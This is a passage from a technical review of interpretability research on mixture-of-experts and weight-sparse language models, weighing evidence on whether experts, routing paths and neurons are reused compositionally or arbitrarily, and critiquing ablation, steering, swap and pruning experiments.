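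Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Demons in the Detail*. Many training programs calculate the penalty separately for each processor's small batch, which may contain only a few documents. In models trained this way, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. When the researchers calculated the penalty over the whole batch, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens, and the models predicted text better. A control that used as few tokens as the small batches, but drew them at random from the whole batch, predicted text almost as well, so the variety of the tokens mattered more than their number.

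The argument therefore applies to some models more than others. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 calculates the penalty over the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3 balances its experts by adjusting the router's scores, without relying on a penalty. Lasy and colleagues mention that OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, but the argument depends on how many of those tokens each calculation of the penalty covered.

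Even strict balancing rules out only experts that specialize in topics. An expert for verbs would satisfy the balancing penalty on legal, medical or sports texts, because all of them contain verbs in similar proportions, and its reuse across them would be compositional.

Mixture-of-experts models can perform well without coherent experts. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) replaced the learned router with a fixed hash function, which assigns each word in the vocabulary to an expert regardless of meaning. The resulting models compared well with those that used learned routers at the time. Each expert received an arbitrary set of words, but the set stayed the same, so the expert could learn to process them.

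### Sorting each expert's features by meaning

Lasy and colleagues tested the hypotheses in a late layer of each model, layer 15 of OLMoE and layer 20 of gpt-oss:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features in each token's vector, with a dictionary of 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss.
2. For each expert, they calculated the margin wᵢ · x − τᵢ, where τᵢ is the k-th largest weighted sum among the other experts. The expert is active when the margin is positive.
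3. They estimated how much each feature adds to the margin. A feature's score for an expert is its average positive contribution on tokens where the expert is active, minus the same average on other tokens.
4. They assigned each feature to at most one expert, and kept the 20 features with the highest scores for each expert.
5. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

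They argue that if an expert served a single domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. If the features were unrelated, they would fall into about 50 · (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters, assuming 50 clusters of equal size. The last two rows of the table show what would happen with unequal clusters.

| Case | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| One domain per expert | 1 |
| OLMoE | 10.8 |
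| gpt-oss | 11.3 |
| Random features, 50 equal clusters | 16.6 |
| Random features, half of them in ten large clusters | 15.3 |
| Random features, half of them in two large clusters | 11.1 |

The observed averages are nearly two thirds of the way from a single domain to random assignment. The gap below random is large, though Lasy and colleagues describe it as slight. With equal clusters, the number of clusters in a randomly filled expert would have a standard deviation of 1.4, so even one expert with 11 clusters would be about four standard deviations below the mean. We would expect averages like these if each expert drew its features at random from only 14 or 15 of the 50 clusters. Two features of the same expert would then share a cluster about 7% of the time, compared with 2% for two random features.

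However, this calculation assumes that the clusters are equal in size. If half of the features were in two large clusters, a random assignment would look just like the real experts. A shuffled baseline, which reassigns the features to experts at random, would avoid this problem.

The test may also make experts look more varied than they are. If a feature supports several experts, only one of them can keep it, and the others must fill their lists with features that predict them less well. Two descriptions can also end up in different clusters because of their wording. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) warns that similarity in a model's hidden states need not match similarity as people judge it. An expert could receive inputs with similar hidden states and still seem to combine unrelated things.

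The feature dictionary adds further uncertainty. If the features were divided evenly between the experts, each OLMoE expert would have 512 and each gpt-oss expert 4,096, so 20 features are a small sample. The OLMoE autoencoder leaves 22% of the variation in the vectors unexplained at layer 15, the most of the four layers studied. A dictionary that reconstructs the vectors poorly can leave out information the router uses. In layer 16 of gpt-oss, where reconstruction was worst, a probe using autoencoder features predicted the active experts less well than one using the same number of raw coordinates, although the features did better in most other layers.

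A simpler test uses neither the dictionary nor the clustering. Lasy and colleagues took 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code, and compared each source's share of an expert's tokens with its share of all tokens. For most pairs of expert and source in gpt-oss, the two shares were similar. This is good evidence that experts are not dedicated to these broad subjects, but experts dedicated to grammatical roles would produce the same result.

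### Describing an expert in words

The descriptions of individual experts read like lists. One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss responds to bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues generated these descriptions by giving a language model examples of the 45 features that best predicted each expert. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages contained tokens that the expert had processed; 15 of them did. The reported F1 score combines the share of those 15 passages that the second model identified with the share of its positive answers that were correct.

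| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

For gpt-oss, the token list is barely better than always answering "active". The descriptions do better on passages that weren't used to write them, so they explain some of the router's decisions, but they leave many unexplained. Longer descriptions also do better. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and 0.03 to the score, as we would expect if each expert has many separate uses.

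Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic and describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Most of their descriptions scored above 0.8, but half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. They also wrote and tested the descriptions using only the 40 passages in which each expert had the largest effect, out of 2 million tokens of text. The average OLMoE expert is active on about 250,000 of those tokens. As with neurons, the strongest examples make an expert look simpler than it is. When Lasy and colleagues used the same method to write descriptions and tested them on more typical passages, the scores fell to 0.38 for gpt-oss and 0.31 for OLMoE.

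Herbst and colleagues also measured how much the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed much more with the vocabulary divided into 5,000 narrow clusters than into 10 broad ones. They take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks, but finer clusters almost always show larger differences, and an expert that promoted 50 unrelated words would produce the same pattern.

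Some experts may have a single function that clustering by topic would miss. One OLMoE expert was mostly active on the "i" in "i.e.", but also on the "j" of "jungle", the "An" of "Answers" and the letter "C" at the start of a file path. These inputs share no topic, but all are fragments that the model has to complete. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs that need similar processing. If they do, some reuse that looks arbitrary by topic would be compositional by function.

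A shortage of experts may not be the only cause of arbitrary reuse, because experts can remain polysemantic even when each layer has many of them. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small language model with 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers, up to 12 of them active per token. Each expert has one input direction and one output direction, like a neuron. The researchers call such experts "monosemantic by construction", but one direction can still serve several unrelated features. When they inspected the ten words that each expert promotes most, only about 15% of the experts had words from a single clear category, and 65% were moderately polysemantic.

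### Paths through the layers

A token passes through many layers, so the sequence of experts it passes through may be unambiguous even if each expert is ambiguous. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the expert with the largest share in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss. With 32 experts in each of these nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths.

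They collected the paths of 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and looked at tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python code.

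To find out where this structure comes from, the researchers split each token's vector into the part that affects which experts a layer selects and the part that does not. The router in gpt-oss compares the token's vector of 2,880 numbers with 32 weight vectors, so it responds only to the part within the space those weight vectors span, which has at most 32 dimensions.

Exact paths exist only for the router-visible part, so the researchers compared the parts by clustering. In each layer, they sorted the tokens into 32 clusters, once by the router-visible part, once by the remainder and once by the full vector. They then grouped tokens that were in the same clusters in all nine layers, sampled 100 groups of each kind and removed the roughly 5% that an automated judge found uninterpretable. They counted how many different tokens appeared among ten samples from each remaining group.

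| Tokens grouped by | Different tokens among ten samples |
|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 4.3 |
| Full vector | 1.4 |
| Remainder | 1.1 |

All three kinds of group were interpretable, but in different ways. Groups based on the remainder consisted mostly of one token repeated, while groups based on the router-visible part contained different tokens with a similar function. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey conclude that the router uses information about a token's function and mostly ignores which word it is.

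The sizes of the two parts could explain some of this difference. The router-visible part has at most 32 dimensions and the remainder has at least 2,848, so the remainder can hold far more detail, such as the identity of the word. Repeating the analysis with 32 random dimensions would show how much it matters which dimensions the router reads.

### Is a path made of reusable parts?

A path can be specific even if none of its experts has a meaning of its own, just as a pair of units can be specific in the arbitrary code for the sixteen coloured shapes. Monosemantic paths are therefore compatible with both compositional and arbitrary reuse.

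Some evidence fits compositional paths. In the six models that Ye, Yuan and Sharkey studied, a probe on the router-visible part predicted the top expert in the same layer with about 99% accuracy, but predicted the top expert in the next layer with only about 35% accuracy. Successive layers seem to sort tokens by different information, as they would if one layer's experts distinguished nouns from verbs and the next layer's distinguished past tense from present. But a different arbitrary code in each layer would produce the same result.

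Long paths can also be specific simply because they rarely repeat. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded each token's top expert in all 24 layers of a model with 16 experts per layer. Over about 7 million tokens, the entropy of the paths was 22.2 bits, equivalent to spreading the tokens evenly over 4.8 million paths. If every token had its own path, the entropy would be about 22.7 bits. Many tokens must therefore have had unique or nearly unique paths, although the researchers did find frequent paths for punctuation, people's names and verbs such as "said". Paths through nine layers repeat more often, but Ye, Yuan and Sharkey don't report what proportion of tokens belong to groups large enough to interpret.

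Gu and colleagues also trained a model in which neighbouring layers share a router. Early in training, they restricted it to its 500 most common paths through the experts, then continued training. Its final accuracy on a set of standard tasks was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. This model evidently didn't need to combine experts freely across layers, since 500 fixed paths worked as well. Free recombination is therefore less likely to be essential to these models, but a model trained without the restriction could still recombine experts systematically.

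A direct test would compare pairs of paths that differ in only one layer, such as two paths that are identical except that one uses expert 5 in layer 12 and the other uses expert 9. If paths have reusable parts, this change should correspond to the same difference in meaning, such as singular to plural, whatever the rest of the path is, whereas if paths are arbitrary code words, the difference would vary unpredictably between pairs. Researchers could also predict the paths of held-out combinations of attributes and compare the accuracy with that for shuffled paths.

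### Neurons inside experts

The neurons in an expert can be much more specific than the expert itself. Herbst and colleagues compared neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models using 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of computer code and LaTeX commands. For each concept, they trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons at a time, in every layer and expert, and reported the best result.

In mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that activated a smaller proportion of their experts tended to do better. For example, Mixtral, which activates 2 of its 8 experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128.

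Part of this advantage could come from the comparison itself, because OLMoE has about 1,050,000 neurons inside its experts and OLMo-7B has about 350,000, which gave three times as many chances to find a good neuron. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral has about 3,670,000 neurons and still scored lower than sparser models. But Mixtral has only 256 experts to choose from, compared with 1,024 in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

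The choice of expert matters because the researchers tested each one only on the tokens it had received. Suppose the test for verbs starts with equal numbers of verbs and other words, but 95% of the tokens that the router assigns to one expert are verbs. Unless the researchers rebalance the data, a probe that always answers "verb" would have an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. The near-perfect scores may therefore reflect the selectivity of both the router and the neurons.

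As with the two-word phrases in ordinary models, a good probe also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic.

### Superposition in small mixture-of-experts models

Experiments on small networks give a theoretical reason to expect cleaner neurons in mixture-of-experts models. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained such networks to reproduce independent features, as Elhage and colleagues had done with dense networks. One dense network represented 10 of 20 features in six dimensions, while a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each represented 8. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but the mixture used one expert at a time, so only features in the same expert could interfere.

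They also compared networks of equal size on 100 features. Splitting a network into more experts reduced the number of features per dimension, and so reduced superposition. In this task, the dense network reproduced its input more accurately than the mixture-of-experts networks at every level of feature sparsity, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features don't overlap, so a feature could still be spread over several neurons in a rotated code. The router tended to assign a feature to an expert that represented it without overlap. In networks with ten experts and ordinary random starting weights, an expert that represented exactly one feature without overlap received 67% of the inputs in which only that feature was present, compared with 10% of inputs overall. But 461 of the 1,000 experts they examined had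 no feature without overlap.

Less superposition doesn't necessarily mean more compositional reuse. The researchers describe a theoretical network that avoids superposition by giving every combination of active features its own expert. With 20 features and two active at a time, it would need 190 experts, and each feature would appear in 19 of them. Features would not interfere with each other, but the experts would form a local code, in which the expert for "red" and "car" shares nothing with the expert for "red" and "hat".

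### How experts and neurons can give different answers

The features in these small networks are independent, so no two are more closely related than any others. Any group of features that shares an expert is arbitrary, even if the expert represents each one cleanly. Experts in a language model could also represent arbitrary groups of features cleanly. For example, an expert that handles spices and C code could contain one neuron for each. Both neurons would be monosemantic even though the expert is polysemantic, so describing the neurons would explain more than describing the expert.

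Conversely, an expert might handle only medical text but have neurons that each respond to an unrelated mixture of drugs, bones and symptoms. Lasy and colleagues studied which tokens the router assigns to an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues used probes to study what happens to those tokens inside it. The first study can therefore find arbitrary reuse, and the second relatively clean neurons, in the same model without contradiction.

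However, arbitrary reuse of experts still affects the neurons inside them. A neuron can be active only when its expert is, and the average OLMoE expert is active on one token in eight. If a neuron's weights detect verbs but the router sends its expert an arbitrary selection of them, the neuron will be inactive on most verbs. "Verb" will then describe what the neuron responds to without predicting when it fires. A full description would be "verbs that the router assigns to this expert", and specifying which verbs those are might require a long list. Probes that use only the expert's own tokens cannot detect this problem, because they leave out the verbs sent to other experts.

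## Interventions: ablating, steering and swapping units

Experiments that change units and measure the output have found some neurons and experts that have the same effect across many different inputs, as compositional reuse predicts. Fewer experiments check what else the change damages, and none described here swaps one component for another across a large set of combinations.

### What each kind of reuse predicts

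Researchers can ablate a unit by fixing its activation at zero or at its average, steer it by making it more or less active than usual, or swap it by silencing it and activating another unit in its place.

If units are reused compositionally, ablating a unit for red should harm performance on all red inputs and no others, while under arbitrary reuse the damage should be scattered across unrelated inputs. Researchers who test only red objects can't distinguish the two, because ablating a unit for "red" would give the same result as ablating a unit for "red, clarinets and Tuesdays".

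A swap is a stricter test. In the compositional code for the sixteen coloured shapes, a red circle activates units 1 and 5. Silencing unit 1 and activating unit 2 gives the code for a blue circle, and the same exchange turns any other red object blue without changing its shape. In the arbitrary code shown earlier, the exchange does something different to each object:

| Before | Units | Units after the swap | After |
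|---|---|---|---|
| green triangle | 1 and 5 | 2 and 5 | blue square |
| red circle | 1 and 6 | 2 and 6 | yellow star |
| yellow square | 1 and 7 | 2 and 7 | red triangle |
| red star | 1 and 8 | 2 and 8 | green circle |

These swaps all produce valid codes only because the sixteen objects use every pair that takes one unit from each group of four. A layer with 8,192 units and k = 8 has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible active sets. Even if it used a billion of them as arbitrary codes, the chance that a swap produced another code in use would be about 2 in 10¹⁸.

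In a spread-feature code, ablating one unit weakens several unrelated features, and swapping one unit usually gives an ambiguous result. Swapping the whole group of units that encodes "red" with the group that encodes "blue" should change only the colour. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this kind of group swap when they moved one feature's activations to another feature's neurons. A successful group swap therefore shows that the network represents components, but not that single units have meanings.

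### Neuron circuits in an ordinary language model

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured m, the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is". They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to m:

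score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v,

where v(x) and v(x′) are the neuron's activations on the two sentences, and the last term is how fast m changes with the activation.

An ordinary gradient describes only very small changes, so it can be misleading here. The researchers instead calculated the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, which holds the attention pattern, the normalisation factors and the smooth part of each neuron's gate fixed at their values for the current input. Each gated neuron still multiplies two sums, which would count its inputs' contributions twice, so they halved the gradient at that point. This method, called RelP, needs one backward pass through the model, while their baseline method needs ten.

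They tested the result on the original model by keeping the highest-scoring neurons and fixing all the others at their average activation, rather than at zero as Korznikov and colleagues did when testing their eleven-neuron circuit. For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs and evaluated them on 40 new ones. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, the circuit reproduced the model's agreement almost perfectly, and removing the circuit eliminated nearly all of that agreement. The model has about 459,000 neurons, though a neuron used at two token positions is counted twice in the circuit sizes.

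Some neurons in the circuit look like reusable components. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, and another is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. A third is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in other languages, so its positive and negative values may have separate uses. The test measures only agreement, so it doesn't show what else these neurons do.

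### How close steering comes to a swap

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model can first work out that the state is Texas. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and chose 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including one of two neurons for Texas, one of six for the idea of a state and one of four for saying a capital.

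Steering a group meant multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer as expected, although the group's descriptions fit the task as well as those of the other groups.

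This experiment was about half of a swap, because the researchers removed "Texas" but did not insert "California" to see if the answer became "Sacramento". They steered the groups on only one question and picked the strength separately for each group. Steering by a negative multiple may also do more than remove "Texas", because a gated neuron's positive and negative activations can have unrelated meanings.

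One test changed the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, at strengths from zero to twice its normal value. In a majority of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence of compositional reuse, because the neuron has a similar role for many different states. The test did not include questions on other subjects, where the neuron might have a second role.

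The researchers calculated scores for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and for each last digit they found neurons that contribute mainly to sums ending in that digit. One of these neurons almost perfectly separated the 1,000 sums ending in 1 from the rest (AUC 0.999). Its automatic description, based on ordinary text, is about the word "and" before lists. If both findings are right, the neuron has a consistent meaning within addition and an apparently unrelated one elsewhere. A researcher who studied only addition would then call it monosemantic.

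### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and tried to make their circuits simpler by limiting the connections between units. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also applied a mild top-k rule that keeps a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

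The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could perform it while all other units were fixed at their average activation over the training text. They call this search pruning. At equal performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on its task.

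One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has two neurons in the first layer. One is active on both kinds of opening mark, and the other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

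This is a compositional code, with one neuron for "opening mark" and another for the kind of mark. The two neurons and the two attention channels that read them have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine. The other connections could give the same units other roles. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's units on general training text and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning there.

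They also ran two tests that come close to a swap. They trained a sparse model to match an existing dense one, along with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. In a double-quoted string, they moved one channel of the sparse model towards the value it would have had in a single-quoted string, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second test, they moved a channel from its value for "return True" towards its value for "while True", and the probability of a colon rose, though less steeply. Both tests used values that the sparse model actually produces, but covered only two units, which the researchers chose by hand.

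### Do pruned circuits match the full model?

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task in the same way as the full model. A 2026 replication trained weight-sparse models on short stories. It confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than those of dense models, but found that pruned circuits can be unfaithful.

The model normally continues a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Mia with "she". The replication used pruning to find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after male names and "when" after female names. A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real pronouns. Training would not have rewarded the full model for the nonsense task, so pruning must have created this behaviour by removing particular units.

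Pruning also changed what units do. One unit was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model.

Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second. New sentences with two names of the same gender were, in effect, a held-out combination test. The full model was right on 81% of them, so it must mostly use the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original sentences, but many of these circuits were almost always wrong on the new ones.

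Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Removing most units shrinks the final vector, and the last LayerNorm then enlarges whatever remains, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. Keeping the LayerNorm scale from the full model made the circuits much larger. This change improved results on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that fixing units at their average is an imperfect test. They argued that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for a random set of units, but pruning searches a huge number of sets and can find the rare ones that help. In a discussion of the replication, one researcher suggested removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the units outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on one combination that happens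 to help.

One weakness of the replication is that it fixed removed units at zero instead of at their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 units to the circuit for the pronoun task.

Other evidence suggests that some of the original circuits are faithful to the full model. One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. If the circuit were an artifact of pruning, the researchers would be unlikely to predict the full model's errors from it.

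Sparse weights alone may not produce simple circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned the weights of a vision transformer after training. The remaining weights became more modular, but with normalisation held fixed, circuits of equal fidelity contained slightly more of the network's units than before pruning. Gao and colleagues applied their constraint during training, which gives a model the chance to learn a different code.

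### Explaining single weights on all kinds of text

Pruning finds what a unit does in one task, which can hide its roles in others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by ablating one weight at a time and measuring the effect on general text. A language model looked at the places where the weight mattered most and wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe them, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". The researchers scored each function f by restoring the weight only where f is true:

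recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀).

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight is present only where f is true. A good description has a recovery close to 1, and restoring the weight only where f is false should give a recovery close to 0. Together, the two checks test the prediction that ablating the weight does damage wherever the description applies and nowhere else.

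The first check required a value of at least 0.75, and the second required a value of at most 0.25. Functions that were true for more than half of all tokens were rejected. A weight counted as robustly explained if its description also held up across ten new text samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Robustly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
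| Sparse, short stories (from the replication) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (from the replication) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The difference between sparse and dense models is large and does not depend on pruning, so it supports weight-sparse training even if some pruned circuits are unfaithful.

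Most nonzero weights still failed, but their reuse may not be arbitrary. Many have effects too small to measure reliably, and the functions can only describe a token and a few of its neighbours. The score of one weight in the string-closing circuit rose from −0.98 to 0.83 when the functions could use up to eight earlier tokens as well as the current one.

The same method can show how a neuron gets its meaning. A neuron for digits has nine nonzero input weights, including separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Together they form a union of related cases, so the neuron's reuse is still compositional. A neuron for speech verbs has some weights that activate it on words like "whispered" and others that suppress it on words like "believed". The suppressing weights seem to make the neuron's meaning more precise.

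### Switching experts on and off

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can control an expert through its router score. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) switches an expert on by raising its score just above the highest in the layer, or off by lowering it just below the lowest. The model then chooses its top k experts as usual, so if an expert it would have chosen is switched off, another takes its place.

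Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested groups of experts in Command A+, which has 128 experts per layer and activates 8, plus one that is always on. For each of six languages or skills, they chose 16 experts based on which tokens the router sent to those experts, and they recorded their predictions before removing any. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the largest side effect was at most a third of the main effect.

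| Experts removed | Rise in loss on their own text | Threshold from random removals | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Only the Arabic group clearly passed once the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. Removing it multiplied the model's perplexity on Arabic by about six. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) The mathematics group looked selective in the table, but when the researchers measured accuracy instead of loss, removing it lowered scores by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and 11 on a general one. The mathematics test had only 25 questions and the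 general one only 80. Whether the Spanish group passed also depended on which texts the researchers used.

These results fit compositional reuse for Arabic, since the same experts matter for Arabic text on many subjects. They are weaker evidence about single experts, because each group contained 16 experts in every layer. The experiments also didn't test whether expert paths have reusable parts.

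*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) applies a similar test to single facts. The researchers looked for the experts a model needs to answer a particular question and switched them off. In GLM-4.5-Air, this left 69 of 381 questions (18%) without a correct answer in any language. Switching off the experts for a different question did only slightly more damage than switching off random ones.

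The damage was therefore selective, but the researchers note that one expert may hold several facts. If the removed experts also held 1,000 unrelated facts out of ten million stored in the model, only one random question in 10,000 would depend on one of those facts. A test with a few hundred questions would almost certainly miss this arbitrary reuse.

Ternovtsii and Bilak changed single experts in their small model, in which each expert has one input and one output direction. Steering the router towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, including prompts unrelated to time, such as "The recipe calls for". Blocking that expert reduced the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking an expert for places reduced the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words like "moreover"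 had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts. When they rewrote the output direction of the place expert, the probability of place words fell by 46% on prompts about places and didn't change on control prompts.

Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. At most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer are active on a token, so a random expert is usually inactive. A better control would block another active expert. Steering also affects more than one expert, since it moves the token closer to some experts and further from others. Steering towards both time and place in the same layer reduced the effect on time words from 567% to 41%. Steering towards time and numbers in different layers kept most of both effects.

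Herbst and colleagues tested the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts by writing prompts on which each expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer. OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so this mostly confirms that the expert was active. The researchers measured contributions but did not remove the experts.

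### When removing a unit does nothing

A unit can represent a component even if removing it does no harm, because other units may serve the same function. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed active experts from OLMoE one after another. In the layers they tested from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 (a perplexity increase of less than 9%). In layer 15, the last layer, the loss rose by 0.155 after two removals and by 0.431 after seven.

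They also tested whether four common measures of the router's behaviour, such as how often it chooses an expert, can predict which experts matter. In three models, none reliably predicted how much harm removing an expert would do to a given token. Salomone and colleagues similarly found that removing up to 32 of the experts most widely shared between kinds of text reduced accuracy on a general test by only about 11 percentage points.

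Backup units can make a compositional unit look unnecessary and can hide the scattered damage that would reveal arbitrary reuse. Researchers can look for a backup by replacing one unit's activation with a multiple of another's. In the circuit for nested lists, two attention layers write similar signals to the same channel. Removing the second signal raised the loss on general text by 0.004, but replacing it with a scaled version of the first raised it by only 0.0007, so the second signal was mostly a copy of the first.

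### Active sets the model never produces

An intervention can also do damage that has little to do with what the unit represents. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) switched off the same half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts in several ways. Perplexity rose from 9 in the intact model to 17 when the remaining experts kept their original routing weights, and to 258,622 when the researchers scaled those weights up to sum to 1.

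Both versions used the same surviving experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite trains with shares that add up to less than 1, so scaling them up makes the experts' output much too large relative to the rest of the vector. In models that train with shares adding up to 1, leaving them unscaled did the most harm. A researcher who used the wrong rule could mistake the damage for evidence that the missing experts were essential.

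Researchers face a similar choice in a top-k layer of neurons, where they can ablate a neuron before or after the top-k selection. If they ablate it after, the layer has only k − 1 active neurons, which normally happens only when fewer than k have positive inputs. If they ablate it before, the next strongest neuron takes its place and may add an unrelated meaning.

Removing some units can also change what others do. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights. The test sentences mentioned two people, and the model had to end each sentence with the right name. All 26 attention heads in the known circuit for this task remained, but the heads that normally promote the right name now worked against it, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. The heads' usual effect therefore depended on neurons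 outside the circuit.

Researchers can avoid extreme values by copying activations from a real input. For example, to change "red" to "blue" in the code for a red hat, they could replace the colour units' activations with those from a blue car. The resulting active set may still be new to the model, but if the code is compositional, later layers should treat it as a blue hat.
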